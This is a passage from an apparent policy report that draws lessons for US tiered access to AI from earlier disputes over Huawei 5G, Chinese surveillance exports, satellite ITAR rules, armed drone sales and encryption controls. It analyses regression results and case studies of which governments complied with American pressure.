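Each theory got its own ordered logit model, a method for outcomes that have a ranking but no known distance between the ranks. The model assumes that every state has an unobserved degree of hostility to Huawei, and that it moves up a category when this hostility passes a cut point. In its usual form, the log-odds of a state scoring above category m are

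log [ P(Y > m) / P(Y ≤ m) ] = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … − τₘ

where the x's are the state's characteristics, the β's are the weights the model estimates for them, and τₘ is the cut point. The weight on having an American alliance was 1.05, so an alliance multiplied the odds of a more hostile position by about 2.9. (The published weights come with five cut points, and a four-point scale has only three. They seem to belong to a six-category version that the researchers ran as a check and that gave much the same results.)

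The patron-client measures best predicted which countries used Huawei in their 5G networks. The article converts their effects into probabilities by varying one characteristic and holding the others in the model at their averages.

| Characteristic of the state | Chance of unrestricted use | Chance of a full ban |
|---|---|---|
| No US alliance | 41% | 2% |
| US alliance | 20% | 6% |
| Fewest US troops | 44% | 2% |
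| Most US troops | 5% | 25% |
| No arms from the US | 31% | 4% |
| Highest share of arms from the US | 8% | 18% |

The number of American troops in a country had the largest effect. A country with the most troops still had only a one in four chance of banning Huawei and about a 70% chance of falling into one of the two middle categories, so dependence on American protection mostly led to partial compliance.

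It didn't always produce that much. South Korea scored 2, although it hosts more American troops than any country except Japan and Germany. The Philippines and Thailand, both treaty allies, scored 1, as did Kuwait and Qatar, which have large American bases.

Larger economies and bigger military spenders were more likely to reject Huawei, perhaps because they could better withstand Chinese retaliation. Distance from Beijing made no difference. States that bought a larger share of their imports from China were somewhat more likely to accept Huawei, though the article's text and table give different levels of statistical significance for that result. Trade with the United States had no detectable effect. If that holds more widely, a country's trade with the United States is a poor predictor of whether it will do what Washington wants about Chinese suppliers. But the trade model covered only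 52 of the 70 states, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

### What the comparison leaves open

With so few states, Christie and colleagues used at most four or five characteristics per model. They therefore never tested the three theories in the same model, so they didn't measure how well troops explained the scores after controlling for economic size, or the reverse. They also couldn't separate dependence on America from a shared fear of China. Japan, for example, hosts the most American troops partly because it worries about China, and it might have excluded Huawei even if America hadn't asked it to.

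Scoring attitudes from news reports also produces some odd results. Iran and Cuba scored 2, making them less welcoming to Huawei than Switzerland, which scored 1, probably because the scale mixes a government's attitude with how far its 5G network had progressed. The scores also reflect a single point in time. Turkey's main fixed-line company signed a 5G memorandum with Huawei in March 2022, which arguably moved the country from 2 to 1, and Canada's ban that May moved it from 3 to 4.

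For this report, the most serious gap in the models is price. None of them includes what Huawei charged, who lent the money, the country's income per head or how much Huawei equipment its operators already owned. Most of the European allies could afford Ericsson, while many of the states without American troops would have struggled to, so some of the apparent effect of American protection may be an effect of income.

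### Japan, Britain and Germany

Unlike the 70-state comparison, case studies can show the order of events. Krolikowski and Hall (2023), in *Non-decision decisions in the Huawei 5G dilemma*, followed three American allies that all traded heavily with China. They found that each government moved towards excluding Huawei while avoiding any single, open decision to do so, which left Beijing with less to retaliate against. They chose these cases to develop this idea, so their study can't show how common the behaviour is.

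Japan was the quickest. On 10 December 2018 its government announced that it would weigh security risks as well as price in its own purchasing, and Prime Minister Shinzo Abe denied that the aim was to exclude any particular company. Within days the major mobile operators announced that they would not use Huawei for 5G. The communications ministry then told companies applying for 5G frequencies to pay attention to the government's purchasing policy. Japan allocates frequencies directly, while Britain and Germany auction them, so an operator that ignored the ministry risked getting no spectrum. The policy also cost operators fairly little, because SoftBank was the only large one with Huawei equipment in its 4G base stations. China hardly reacted to Japan's policy, but it denounced Australia, which had announced its ban openly, and Chinese purchases of Australian goods fell.

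Britain already had much more Huawei equipment in its networks. BT had used it since the 2000s, and a dedicated centre had been testing it for security flaws since 2010. In January 2020 Boris Johnson's government hedged between suppliers by keeping Huawei out of the core and limiting it to 35% of the rest. Eddie Lister, Johnson's chief of staff, told a Huawei lobbyist, "We want the technology, we want it rolled out." Pompeo and President Trump urged Johnson to go further. Thirty-eight of Johnson's own members of parliament voted for a full ban that spring, and by May the rebels had enough support to defeat the government.

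Then the US Commerce Department changed its export rules to restrict Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre concluded in July that Huawei's products would become less secure and harder to verify. The British government banned new purchases and ordered operators to remove all Huawei 5G equipment by 2027. It said the US rule had made this unavoidable.

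It's hard to say how much the rule itself mattered. Johnson was about to lose the argument in parliament anyway, and an American regulation gave him a technical reason to retreat that Beijing could not so easily blame on him. But the rule did change Huawei's product, and in that respect it resembles today's chip controls on Chinese AI developers. Britain moved away from Huawei after America cut off the company's supply of parts, but America had not cut Britain off from anything.

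Germany had the most Chinese equipment to replace. It made up 65% of Deutsche Telekom's 4G network, 55% of Vodafone's and 50% of Telefónica's. Leaked documents from 2020 show Deutsche Telekom managers calling a ban "Armageddon" and estimating that replacement would take five years and cost €3 billion. Chancellor Angela Merkel wanted to let Huawei compete, and German carmakers feared for their sales in China. Parliament overruled her in April 2021 with a law that lets the interior ministry judge a supplier's political trustworthiness as well as its technology. The law did not name Huawei, and the ministry took three more years to settle terms with the operators.

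American pressure influenced Britain, Germany and Japan, mainly through the threat to intelligence sharing. In Germany it also caused resentment, because the United States had spied on German officials and many people found its ambassador heavy-handed. The cost of replacing equipment seems to explain how quickly each country acted better than it explains what each decided. Japan, which had the least Huawei equipment installed, took weeks. Britain set a removal deadline seven years away, and Germany's operators still have Huawei antennas on their masts.

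### Price, credit and what is already on the masts

The equipment an operator already had affected its choice of 5G supplier. Most operators launched 5G by adding new radios to an existing 4G network, and radios from different makers often worked together poorly. An operator with Huawei 4G base stations that wanted Ericsson for 5G might have to replace much of its 4G equipment too. Staying with Huawei would save it that expense, in addition to Huawei's lower price.

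Huawei's advantage was often even greater in poorer countries. It built most of Brazil's 4G network and, by a widely repeated estimate, around 70% of the 4G networks in Africa. Christie and colleagues record in the notes behind their scores that all three of Algeria's major operators had deals with Huawei and that the country's priority was improving its 4G service. In Angola, Huawei had put $60 million into two technology centres. To act on American warnings about 5G, governments in this position would have had to pay to address a problem they did not feel they had, in networks they had not yet built.

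Credit also helped Huawei. In 2009 the China Development Bank, a state bank, agreed to a credit line of up to $30 billion for Huawei's customers abroad to buy its equipment. An operator in a country where commercial loans are expensive might care more about the interest rate than the price of a base station. The United States eventually tried the same method, but for a single project, whereas Chinese lending spanned two decades. In 2021 the US development finance agency offered up to $500 million to a consortium building a second mobile network in Ethiopia, on condition that it spend none of the money on Huawei or ZTE.

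Two explanations fit the poorer countries about equally well: they had no American protection to lose, and they had the strongest financial reasons to stay with Huawei. Germany helps test both explanations because it had a lot of Huawei equipment and a lot of American protection. It moved away from Huawei, as the United States wanted, but only as fast as its operators could afford.

### Europe at the end of 2026

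Germany has continued to move away from Huawei. According to heise online's *5G Security Network*, the government confirmed to parliament in March 2026 that it had signed binding contracts with the three big operators. The operators must remove critical Huawei and ZTE components from their 5G cores by the end of 2026, and replace the critical functions of the two suppliers' network management systems by the end of 2029. The government said it had no information on what this would cost the operators.

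Those contracts don't cover most of the antennas and base stations, which make up the bulk of the network. But in November the newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the German network regulator was considering whether to class 5G base stations as sensitive for the first time. According to *L’Allemagne envisage d’élargir les restrictions visant les équipements chinois dans ses réseaux* (Semlali, 2026), this could lead to a ban on Chinese-made base stations, which operators would find hard to replace piece by piece because Huawei and ZTE sell them as integrated systems. The German government had not decided by early December.

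El Español's *Alemania allana el camino para expulsar a Huawei mientras que España decide* (2026) reported in October that the Spanish government, unlike Germany's, would keep Huawei in its mobile networks. Spain and Germany are the two EU members most exposed to Chinese suppliers. Both belong to NATO and host American forces, so the patron-client theory does not explain why they differ.

The European Commission has been trying to impose a common policy on member states. Its 5G Security Toolbox of 2020 only recommended measures. In January 2026, the Commission proposed binding rules in a revised Cybersecurity Act, including a 36-month deadline for removing equipment from high-risk suppliers. Governments have since asked for a more flexible deadline that considers each network's condition and the available alternatives, according to Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove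 risky suppliers from 5G*.

The Commission also wanted the power to designate whole countries as cyber security risks. *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security* (Kitson, 2026), drawing on Politico, reports that member states had dropped this by the end of November because they feared Chinese economic retaliation. They kept the power to ban individual companies' equipment. This is close to what Japan did in 2018, because it allows a ban on the equipment without any document naming China.

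Operators have opposed the plan because of its cost. Seventeen chief executives warned in September that it could cost the industry up to €40 billion, according to Euronews' *European telecoms execs push back against planned Huawei crackdown* (2026). The Austrian operator Magenta Telekom attributes the same figure to the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, so this is probably a single estimate, and it comes from the companies that would pay. Magenta's competitor Drei estimated that replacing its own equipment on a large scale would cost several hundred million euros for several thousand sites, or something like €100,000 a site, according to Xinhua's *Austrian operators warn of costs, long timelines as certain EU countries move* (2026). Xinhua is Chinese state media and had a strong motive to seek out these complaints, but the companies made them on the record.

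US allies now find American pressure easier to ignore. In May 2026 Joshua Young, the State Department's China coordinator, told officials in Brussels that NATO members should spend defence-related money on replacing Huawei equipment. One person familiar with the meeting thought Germany was the target. The allies, who had grown used to contradictory messages from Washington, did not respond on the spot, according to Stan (2026), in *US urges NATO allies to use defence funds to replace Huawei*. But Germany was already tightening its rules for its own reasons, and its interior ministry now cites a changed security situation in Europe when it discusses Chinese equipment.

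### No American network to withhold

In the 5G dispute, the United States asked other countries to turn down a Chinese product, whereas under tiered access to AI it withholds an American one. This difference limits almost every lesson we can draw from the dispute about tiered access.

The United States had no leading American 5G network to withhold from countries that chose Huawei. Cisco, the biggest American company in the field, did not sell a complete one, and Krolikowski and Hall note that few people saw it as a plausible alternative to Huawei in Europe. Operators that dropped Huawei bought from Ericsson, Nokia or Samsung. A government that followed American advice therefore still had several willing suppliers, though it paid more and perhaps waited longer. Ignoring the advice put a government's intelligence relationship with Washington at risk.

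So none of the 70 states turned to Huawei because an American company was forbidden to supply it. Their scores show which countries resist a Chinese supplier when Washington objects. Critics of tiered access, however, make a claim about countries that want to buy American technology but can't, or can't buy enough.

Compliance over 5G also did not earn a country better access to AI later. Poland and Romania were two of the six states with a full ban on Huawei in 2021, and the Diffusion Rule put both in its middle tier. Ireland and South Korea, which had not ruled out Huawei, were in the top tier.

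## What decided which governments bought Chinese surveillance systems?

Surveillance equipment is a closer parallel to AI than 5G is, because American companies sold competing products and a few later refused some customers. It also offers a first test of the critics' claim about norms, since many observers expected governments that bought Chinese cameras to adopt Chinese policing methods too.

The products range from single cameras to city-wide "safe-city" systems, a name that Huawei made common. Face recognition software measures faces in images or video and looks for matches in a database, such as a police list of wanted people. Greitens's *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports* (2020) describes the core of a safe-city system as a platform that combines camera feeds with number-plate readings, criminal records and other government databases, and displays the results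 in a command centre. Several companies may supply parts of one system, and some cities reportedly mix Chinese and Western layers.

### Four counts of the buyers

*The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (Feldstein, 2019), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, used news reports, company documents and other public sources to compile an index of AI surveillance in 176 countries. It found at least 75 governments using the technology. Chinese companies supplied 63 countries and American companies supplied 32. Huawei alone supplied at least 50, while NEC of Japan, the largest non-Chinese supplier, supplied 14. The index records only whether a country has the technology, so one small project counts as much as a national network. The trade publication IPVM objected in *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper* that Feldstein had missed many publicly documented sales and counted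 ordinary video cameras as AI.

Greitens used a stricter definition, counting a country only if it had adopted a whole policing platform rather than just some Chinese cameras. Her team still found Chinese platforms in at least 80 countries between 2008 and 2019. In CSIS's *Watching Huawei's “Safe Cities”* (2019), Jonathan Hillman and Maesea McCalpin looked only at Huawei and found 73 safe-city agreements in 52 countries. Their count includes memoranda of understanding, so Huawei may never have built some of these systems.

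*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) has the largest dataset, with 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021. China accounted for 250 of them and the United States for 215. The researchers started from Feldstein's sources, added the websites and press coverage of surveillance companies, and had research assistants check each deal that their software flagged. American companies may keep quiet about sales to autocracies, but the main results were similar without American exports. The data end before any of the tiered-access measures of 2025 and 2026.

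### Regime type

These studies seem to disagree about whether autocracies are the main customers. Feldstein found AI surveillance in 51% of liberal democracies and 37% of closed autocracies, and Greitens found little relation between how democratic a country was and whether it had a Chinese platform. But 71% of Huawei's agreements were in countries classed as partly free or not free by Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights.

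That last figure is less striking given that about 56% of the world's countries fell into those two classes in 2018. Countries rated not free had 27% of Huawei's agreements and made up 26% of the world's countries, so they were hardly overrepresented. Partly free countries were overrepresented, with 44% of the agreements and 30% of the countries. Hillman and McCalpin also found that a country's income predicted adoption about as well as its freedom rating. Most of Huawei's agreements were in middle-income countries.

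Beraja and colleagues' figures for the 100 largest economies help to reconcile the studies.

| Average number of deals per importing country, 2008–2021 | Mature democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| From all other countries | 14.2 | 5.5 |
| Total | 18.2 | 8.5 |

Mature democracies bought about twice as much surveillance technology as weak democracies and autocracies, probably in part because they are richer. But only 9% of their deals were with Chinese companies, compared with 26% for the less democratic group. Regime type therefore predicts whom a government buys from better than whether it buys at all. Even in the less democratic group, nearly two-thirds of the deals went to companies from neither China nor the United States.

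China might simply trade more with such countries in general. To allow for this, the economists compared its exports of surveillance AI with its exports of other advanced goods, using a model of the form

P(trade) = β₀ + β₁ · Autocracy + β₂ · AI + β₃ · (Autocracy × AI) + controls

where "Autocracy" includes weak democracies and the controls include the size of the buyer's economy and its distance from China. β₃ measures how much more surveillance AI leans towards autocracies than China's other advanced exports do. It came to 0.22, or 22 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.10. For American exports it was close to zero. The Chinese estimate isn't very precise. When the economists added controls for legal system and religion, it stayed at 0.22 but no longer met the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

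### Crime and unrest

Officials who bought these systems mostly talked about crime. Greitens found that countries with high crime rates and countries of strategic importance to Beijing were more likely to adopt Chinese platforms, though her paper doesn't give the statistics behind either finding. The buyers were often mayors, governors or police chiefs who needed to show results before an election. They could get a packaged Chinese system running faster than the more open kind that American officials preferred.

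The systems did not always deliver those results. Huawei claimed that crime fell 46% in 2015 in the parts of Kenya its equipment covered. Hillman and McCalpin checked this claim against Kenyan police figures, which show a smaller fall in Nairobi and a slight rise in Mombasa. By 2017, reported crime in Nairobi was higher than before the system was installed. Another Huawei presentation claimed that "citizen satisfaction" in an unnamed city had risen from 60.2% to 98.3%.

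Political control was also a motive. Beraja and colleagues found that weak democracies and autocracies were more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years of unusual unrest. A one-standard-deviation increase in unrest raised the chance of a deal that year by 7 to 10 percentage points. They found no such pattern in mature democracies or in purchases of American surveillance AI. Comparing each country with itself in other years gives better evidence of motive than comparing different countries. The evidence is still fairly weak, because the lower estimate is not statistically significant at the 5% level and the measure of unrest counts news reports of investigations and expressions of disapproval as well as riots.

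Fighting crime and political control are hard to separate in practice, because a camera that a mayor buys to catch muggers can also track an opposition candidate. A government doesn't have to decide in advance which use it wants more.

### Loans, prices and rival suppliers

Chinese credit made some of the sales possible. In 2018 the Philippine government agreed to have Huawei and another Chinese company build a 12,000-camera system for nearly $400 million, with a loan from China's export-import bank covering 94% of the cost. Feldstein names Kenya, Laos, Mongolia, Uganda and Uzbekistan as countries that might not have obtained the technology without soft loans, which carry easier terms than commercial ones. In Mauritius the loan required the government to hire Chinese contractors, so a non-Chinese rival would have needed its own source of finance to compete.

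Beraja and colleagues found no sign that countries receiving more Chinese aid bought more Chinese surveillance AI. But they measured each country's total aid, which could easily miss the effect of a single loan for a camera network. The effect of price is even harder to assess. The median contract was worth $22.5 million for Chinese sellers and $21.5 million for others, but they had values for only about 5% of deals and didn't know how much equipment each deal covered.

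Many governments bought from both sides. Feldstein's appendix, which lists key suppliers in each place, names a Chinese company in 61 places outside China and the United States. In 32 of them, it also names an American, European or Japanese company. The true number is probably higher because the lists are incomplete. In Saudi Arabia, Huawei was helping to build safe cities, NEC was selling face-recognition cameras and Britain's BAE had sold mass surveillance systems. Officials in Thailand described this kind of hedging to Feldstein, saying they always tried to balance foreign powers.

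Poorer buyers seem to have had less choice. The appendix lists a Chinese company in eleven sub-Saharan African countries, and of these only Kenya also had a Western or Japanese one. PONARS Eurasia's *Chinese Artificial Intelligence Projects Expand in Eurasian Cities* describes most of the former Soviet region as a "competition-free zone" for Chinese companies, but notes that the big cities of Russia and Kazakhstan, which are wealthier, attracted somewhat more suppliers. This suggests that Western companies avoided poorer markets rather than being barred from them.

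Some American companies did turn customers away, which is the closest the surveillance market came to tiered access. Of the 23 American companies in Beraja and colleagues' data, three announced bans on some sales, beginning with Microsoft in 2018. Microsoft would not sell to police departments, Google would not sell to any government, and IBM excluded some types of regime. If these bans had pushed autocracies towards China, Chinese sales should have begun to skew towards autocracies only afterwards. The economists reran their analysis on deals from before 2018 and found that the skew already existed.

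The refusals therefore did not create the preference for Chinese suppliers. They may have strengthened it, because the estimate for the earlier period was smaller. That comparison is rough, though, because it leaves out more than half the deals. A buyer that IBM turned down could still go to twenty other American companies, or to suppliers in Germany or Japan. A government ban on sales by all of a country's suppliers would leave buyers far fewer alternatives.

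### Selection and influence

Some writers think that Chinese norms spread with the equipment. Breaking Defense (2023) described surveillance technology as spreading "along with Chinese-style laws and policies", and American University's *Stopping the Spread* argues that China exports a whole security model to its neighbours. On this view, the purchase influences the buyer's laws or policing. The alternative explanation is selection, where governments that already want to watch their citizens more closely choose vendors who will help them.

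Governments that buy Chinese surveillance systems can be more likely to tighten political control than those that don't, even if the systems have no effect, because governments already planning to tighten control may be more likely to buy them. Suppose that 40 of 100 governments have such plans, and that 30 of those 40 buy the systems, along with 15 of the other 60. If all 40 carry out their plans over the next decade and no other government tightens control, 67% of the buyers will have done so, compared with 18% of the non-buyers. An observer might attribute this difference to the systems, although the governments made their plans before buying them.

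Beraja and colleagues' results on elections show the same problem in real countries. Among 46 weak democracies and autocracies, election quality declined more between the mid-2000s and the end of the 2010s in those that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest. One of the 21 heavier buyers became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 lighter buyers.

But purchases of American surveillance AI were associated with a similar decline. A one-standard-deviation increase in purchases during unrest was associated with a fall in the economists' index of 0.67 for American equipment and 0.56 for Chinese equipment, though the American estimate was much less certain. It's hard to see how American equipment would have spread Chinese norms, so a likelier explanation is that governments increasing their political control buy surveillance technology from whoever will sell it. The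 economists write that the purchases and the decline may be "joint outcomes" of a move towards political control. They also found that weak democracies and autocracies imported more Chinese arms in years of unrest. Mature democracies that bought Chinese surveillance AI showed no consistent decline.

Even when a government's intentions determine what it buys, the equipment can do harm by making the government better at carrying them out. Feldstein recounts a Wall Street Journal investigation that found Huawei technicians had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia intercept their opponents' messages and track their phones. Huawei denied this. Huawei employees also encouraged Ugandan security officials to visit Algiers and study its video surveillance system, and Uganda then bought a similar one for $126 million. On this account, the officials who asked for help already wanted to spy on their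 opponents, and Huawei supplied the skill and an example to follow.

### Lahore and the "Beijing effect"

Erie and Streinz argue in *The Beijing Effect* (2021) that governments want Chinese-built networks and are also attracted to "data sovereignty", China's principle that a state should control the data within its borders. Some governments, they say, imitate parts of China's approach without any pressure from Beijing. Erie and Streinz reject the idea that China simply exports its system of government with its technology, because scholars can't agree on what the "China model" is, non-democratic states differ too much to be interchangeable, and buyers don't just copy what a seller gives them. The paper's title plays on the "Brussels effect", in which companies follow European Union rules worldwide because they need access to the European market. China's influence depends much more on the infrastructure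 its companies build.

Their main case is Pakistan, where they interviewed people between 2017 and 2020. In 2016 Huawei won an $84.7 million contract for a safe-city system in Lahore, with a command centre and about 10,000 cameras. The army and intelligence services later began to use safe-city networks designed for police work and traffic control. Members of civil society said that the provincial safe-city authority was also removing material from the internet, a power that belonged to the national telecoms regulator. The discovery of undisclosed Wi-Fi transmitters in the camera cabinets caused further controversy.

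Pakistan had much of the legal basis for surveillance before Huawei arrived. A 1996 law let the government monitor communications and limited the use of encryption, and the national identity database that safe-city projects draw on rests on an ordinance from 2000. Erie and Streinz describe a "latent convergence" between Pakistani and Chinese approaches, which Chinese projects then catalysed. This is mostly selection, in that Pakistan bought systems that suited its existing approach, but the projects also had some influence on how fast and how far surveillance spread. The size of that influence can't be determined from one country. Pakistan had been fighting terrorism for decades, and its security services might have used an IBM command centre in the same way.

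Some buyers with stronger constraints at home insisted on different terms. When citizens in Malta objected to face recognition in a safe-city project with Huawei, the project's director said Huawei would not operate the equipment and all data would stay in the country. In Belgrade, watchdog groups questioned whether Huawei's planned 1,000 cameras complied with Serbian data protection law. Greitens notes that nobody has published systematic information on how many contracts contain safeguards like Malta's.

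Norms can also spread without equipment. Su and Zhang (2025), in *Adaptive Sovereignty*, note that China's data protection laws drew on the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, though Beijing did not adopt the European view of privacy as a fundamental right and kept broad surveillance powers. Technical standards can spread norms too. Greitens cites a 2019 Financial Times report that Chinese companies had made every proposal for surveillance technology standards since 2016 at the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, and that the agency had approved half of them. A city that buys its cameras from a Japanese company could therefore still end up with a standard written in China.

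## What happened when the United States restricted exports of satellites, drones and encryption?

The US government restricted exports of satellites, armed drones and encryption software, all of which American companies sold and foreigners wanted. These cases can show what happens when a government stops all of its country's companies from supplying a buyer. The 5G and surveillance camera cases can't, because the United States had no 5G network to withhold, and a police force that IBM turned away could try other American companies. The US government also ran the only dependable satellite navigation system, which its European allies chose to duplicate although they could use it for free.

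### Satellites

In 1996 the United States moved commercial satellites from the State Department's rules for weapons, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), to the Commerce Department's lighter rules for goods with both civil and military uses. The same year a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite failed. Two American companies, Loral and Hughes, allegedly helped China work out why this rocket and an earlier one had crashed, and officials feared the advice would improve Chinese missiles. Congress responded with a law that put all satellites and their parts back under ITAR from 1999 (Hoffner, 2020, *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”*).

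The change put satellites under an existing ban on arms transfers to China. Other countries could still buy, but an American company needed a licence to export even a minor part, and a European company that built the part into a satellite needed further permission to sell the satellite on. The government rarely refused close partners. In 2011 the Defense Department reviewed 1,935 licence applications for satellite parts going to 36 of these countries. It approved 95.7% without conditions and rejected or sent back only 0.3%, according to the Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012). Buyers in those countries who avoided American parts did so mostly because of delays and the risk that Washington would block a later resale.

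Foreign buyers had alternatives to American satellites. Five companies dominated the market for large communications satellites, and two of them, Alcatel and Astrium, were European. The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry* reports that Chinese operators bought no satellites subject to American rules after 1999 and instead placed more than six orders with European and Israeli makers. In 2003 the Arab operator Arabsat chose Astrium over its usual supplier, Lockheed Martin, mainly because it feared licensing delays. Telesat of Canada also chose Astrium, and Nigeria and Venezuela bought Chinese satellites.

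Manufacturers changed their suppliers too. An executive at Com Dev, a Canadian maker of satellite parts, said in Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008) that his company had cut its reliance on American components because "the delays in getting licenses are unacceptable". Alcatel went furthest by marketing an "ITAR-free" satellite, supposedly without any parts that ITAR covered, which customers could launch on Chinese rockets. Alcatel's market share rose from about 10% in 1998 to more than 20% in 2004.

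Analysts disagree about how much business the rule cost American companies. Their share of the world's satellite manufacturing revenue fell from 63% in 1996–1998 to 41% in 2002–2005, and BIS repeated those figures in its *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014) when it made the case for reform. Hoffner objects that the share had nearly recovered by 2009 and reached 69% in 2013, while ITAR still applied. The industry also records revenue in the year of launch, often three years or more after the order. ITAR-free satellites can explain little of the fall, because the first one did not launch until April 2005. The dot-com crash, which bankrupted several American satellite operators, probably explains more.

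Market share is also a noisy measure. It dropped from 64% to 46% in 2023 because manufacturers delivered fewer expensive intelligence spacecraft, according to SpaceNews. It rose to 69% in 2024, according to figures in the Satellite Industry Association's *Historic Number of Launches Powers Commercial Satellite Industry Growth*, then fell to 47% in 2025 (Satellite Industry Association, 2026).

The contracts that buyers are known to have moved give a better idea of the loss. The market was worth $10.2 billion in 2004, so losing 22 percentage points of it would cost about $2.2 billion a year. The Space Review, which blames the rule for much of the decline, estimated losses of $2.5 billion to $6 billion over roughly six years, or at most $1 billion a year. American companies, which wanted looser rules, later told BIS that export controls had cost them between $988 million and $2 billion in sales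 from 2009 to 2012. The evidence suggests that the controls did reduce American sales, heavily in China and modestly elsewhere, but probably caused less than half of the fall in market share.

The "ITAR-free" satellites had contained controlled American parts all along. Thales Alenia Space, which had taken over Alcatel's satellite business, announced that American suppliers had been misclassifying components since about 2000, SpaceNews reported. The company had dropped the product line by 2013.

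In November 2014 the United States moved most civil satellites back to the Commerce Department's rules. It kept the ban on sending any American content to China, so the customers who had most wanted ITAR-free satellites gained nothing. The American share had already recovered, so it's hard to see any effect of the reform in the sales figures. The reform also didn't end European distrust. France's space minister has since called for "ITAR-free constellations" with no American "kill switch", according to ARY News' *EU should only buy European components for defence, France space minister says*.

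### Armed drones

The American limits on drone exports came from an agreement about missiles. Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary arrangement from 1987, presume against exporting unmanned systems that can carry more than 500 kilograms further than 300 kilometres. The limits covered drones because those of the 1980s mostly flew one way, like missiles. They later covered the American Reaper too, although it returns to base and lands. The United States supplied armed drones to Britain in 2007 but to no other country until it supplied France in 2019, according to Drone Wars' *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025). The Stimson Center notes that the Obama administration opposed a sale to Jordan and that the United Arab Emirates could buy only a version of the Predator that cannot carry weapons.

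China never joined the regime. It said that its export models fell just below the limits anyway, and it attached few conditions to how buyers used them. By the late 2010s it had sold armed drones to Egypt, Jordan, Iraq, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, all of them American security partners, according to The Economist's *Predator pricing*. The United States had refused to sell an armed Predator to the Emirates, a close partner, which then bought China's Wing Loong II. Critics of tiered access fear the same sequence with AI.

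In *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*, Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2020) counted 18 countries that obtained armed drones between 2011 and 2019. Only the United States, Britain and Israel had them before 2011. Eleven of the 18 bought from China, and nine of those were not democracies when they first bought them, according to the full essay republished by Majalla. Non-democracies were more than eight times as likely as democracies to acquire armed drones in those years.

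Those figures could mean that non-democracies want armed drones more than democracies do. To test this, Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022), in *Who's prone to drone?*, tracked countries year by year from 1994 to 2019 and examined what predicted whether they pursued or obtained the weapons. Regime type made no significant difference up to 2010. From 2011, when China entered the export market, non-democracies became significantly more likely to pursue armed drones and to obtain them. They conclude that China had removed an obstacle that mostly affected non-democracies. They also found that terrorism and other security threats mattered, and that states seeking status were more likely to pursue the drones.

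The change in timing supports their explanation, but not conclusively. So few countries obtained armed drones before 2011 that a difference between regimes would have been hard to detect, though the researchers also had data on countries that tried to obtain them. Their result also concerns China's entry as a seller, and doesn't show how many of its customers had asked the United States first. Some might have bought Chinese drones even if American ones had been available.

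Turkey overtook China as a seller of armed drones. CNAS's *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) records 69 sales of armed drones by Turkey, China and the United States to 40 countries from 2018 to September 2023. Turkey made 65% of these sales, China 26% and the United States 8%. Turkish drones had performed well in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine, and Turkey delivered them quickly. Jordan had already put its six Chinese CH-4 drones up for sale in 2019, according to Janes. Many countries that could not buy American drones therefore bought drones from Turkey, a NATO member.

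The United States loosened its drone export policy in July 2020 by treating drones slower than 800 kilometres an hour as if they fell below the missile limits. Jack Watling, a land warfare expert quoted in RUSI's *Pentagon is scrambling as China ‘sells the hell out of’ armed drones* (2019), said that an earlier easing had come partly after the Emirates started buying from China. The Emirates were then among the first to be approved for armed American drones under the 2020 policy, so buying from China doesn't seem to have hurt their access.

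American sales did not recover quickly, and CNAS found that armed drone exports were still rare three years later. In September 2025 the State Department went further and said it would review drone exports much as it reviews those of fighter aircraft. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) reports that this could allow Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 Reapers. Some buyers still want the best American product even at a high price. Shephard's *How the evolving MQ-9B is opening new markets for GA-ASI* reports that the Reaper's maker has signed $12 billion of deals for the drone's newest version.

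### Encryption

Encryption software scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. A 56-bit key has about 72 quadrillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number an eavesdropper may have to try. For most of the 1990s, American companies could export weak encryption fairly easily but needed a licence for strong encryption, because intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages.

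Foreign companies already sold comparable encryption products, since most other industrialised countries had looser controls, as WilmerHale's *New Encryption Export Regulations May Be Changed Again Soon* points out. People could also copy the American software. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed source code of PGP, an American encryption program, because the export rules covered software but not books. Once one copy was abroad, anyone could make more for free. A foreign bank therefore did not need to wait for an American licence. However, the evidence that alternatives existed is much stronger than the evidence of how many customers chose them.

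The United States loosened its encryption controls in stages. In 1998 it relaxed controls on 56-bit encryption, and in September 1999 it announced that companies could export encryption with keys of any length to most users after a technical review, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. The final rules followed in January 2000. In December 2000 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate export controls, dropped its own 64-bit limit on mass-market encryption, according to Koops's *Crypto Law Survey*.

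The policy changed for reasons besides foreign competition. Software companies and privacy groups had lobbied for years, and in 1999 an appeals court ruled that the controls on source code violated free speech. The security agencies had also changed their position. According to Chalmers, John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, said the agencies had written the first draft of the new policy.

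According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), the US government still reviewed encryption products before sale, collected reports on exports, and could require a licence for strong encryption going to foreign governments and militaries. But it no longer tried to keep strong encryption from ordinary foreign users, who could get it anyway.

### Satellite navigation

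The United States withheld very little from Europe in satellite navigation. The Global Positioning System (GPS) belongs to the American military, but anyone can receive its civilian signal for free, and allied forces could use the more precise military one. Until May 2000 the United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal, so positions could be wrong by up to 100 metres. European governments worried that it might degrade the signal again or switch it off over a region in a crisis, and they had no contract guaranteeing service. They also wanted European companies to share in the market for receivers and related services.

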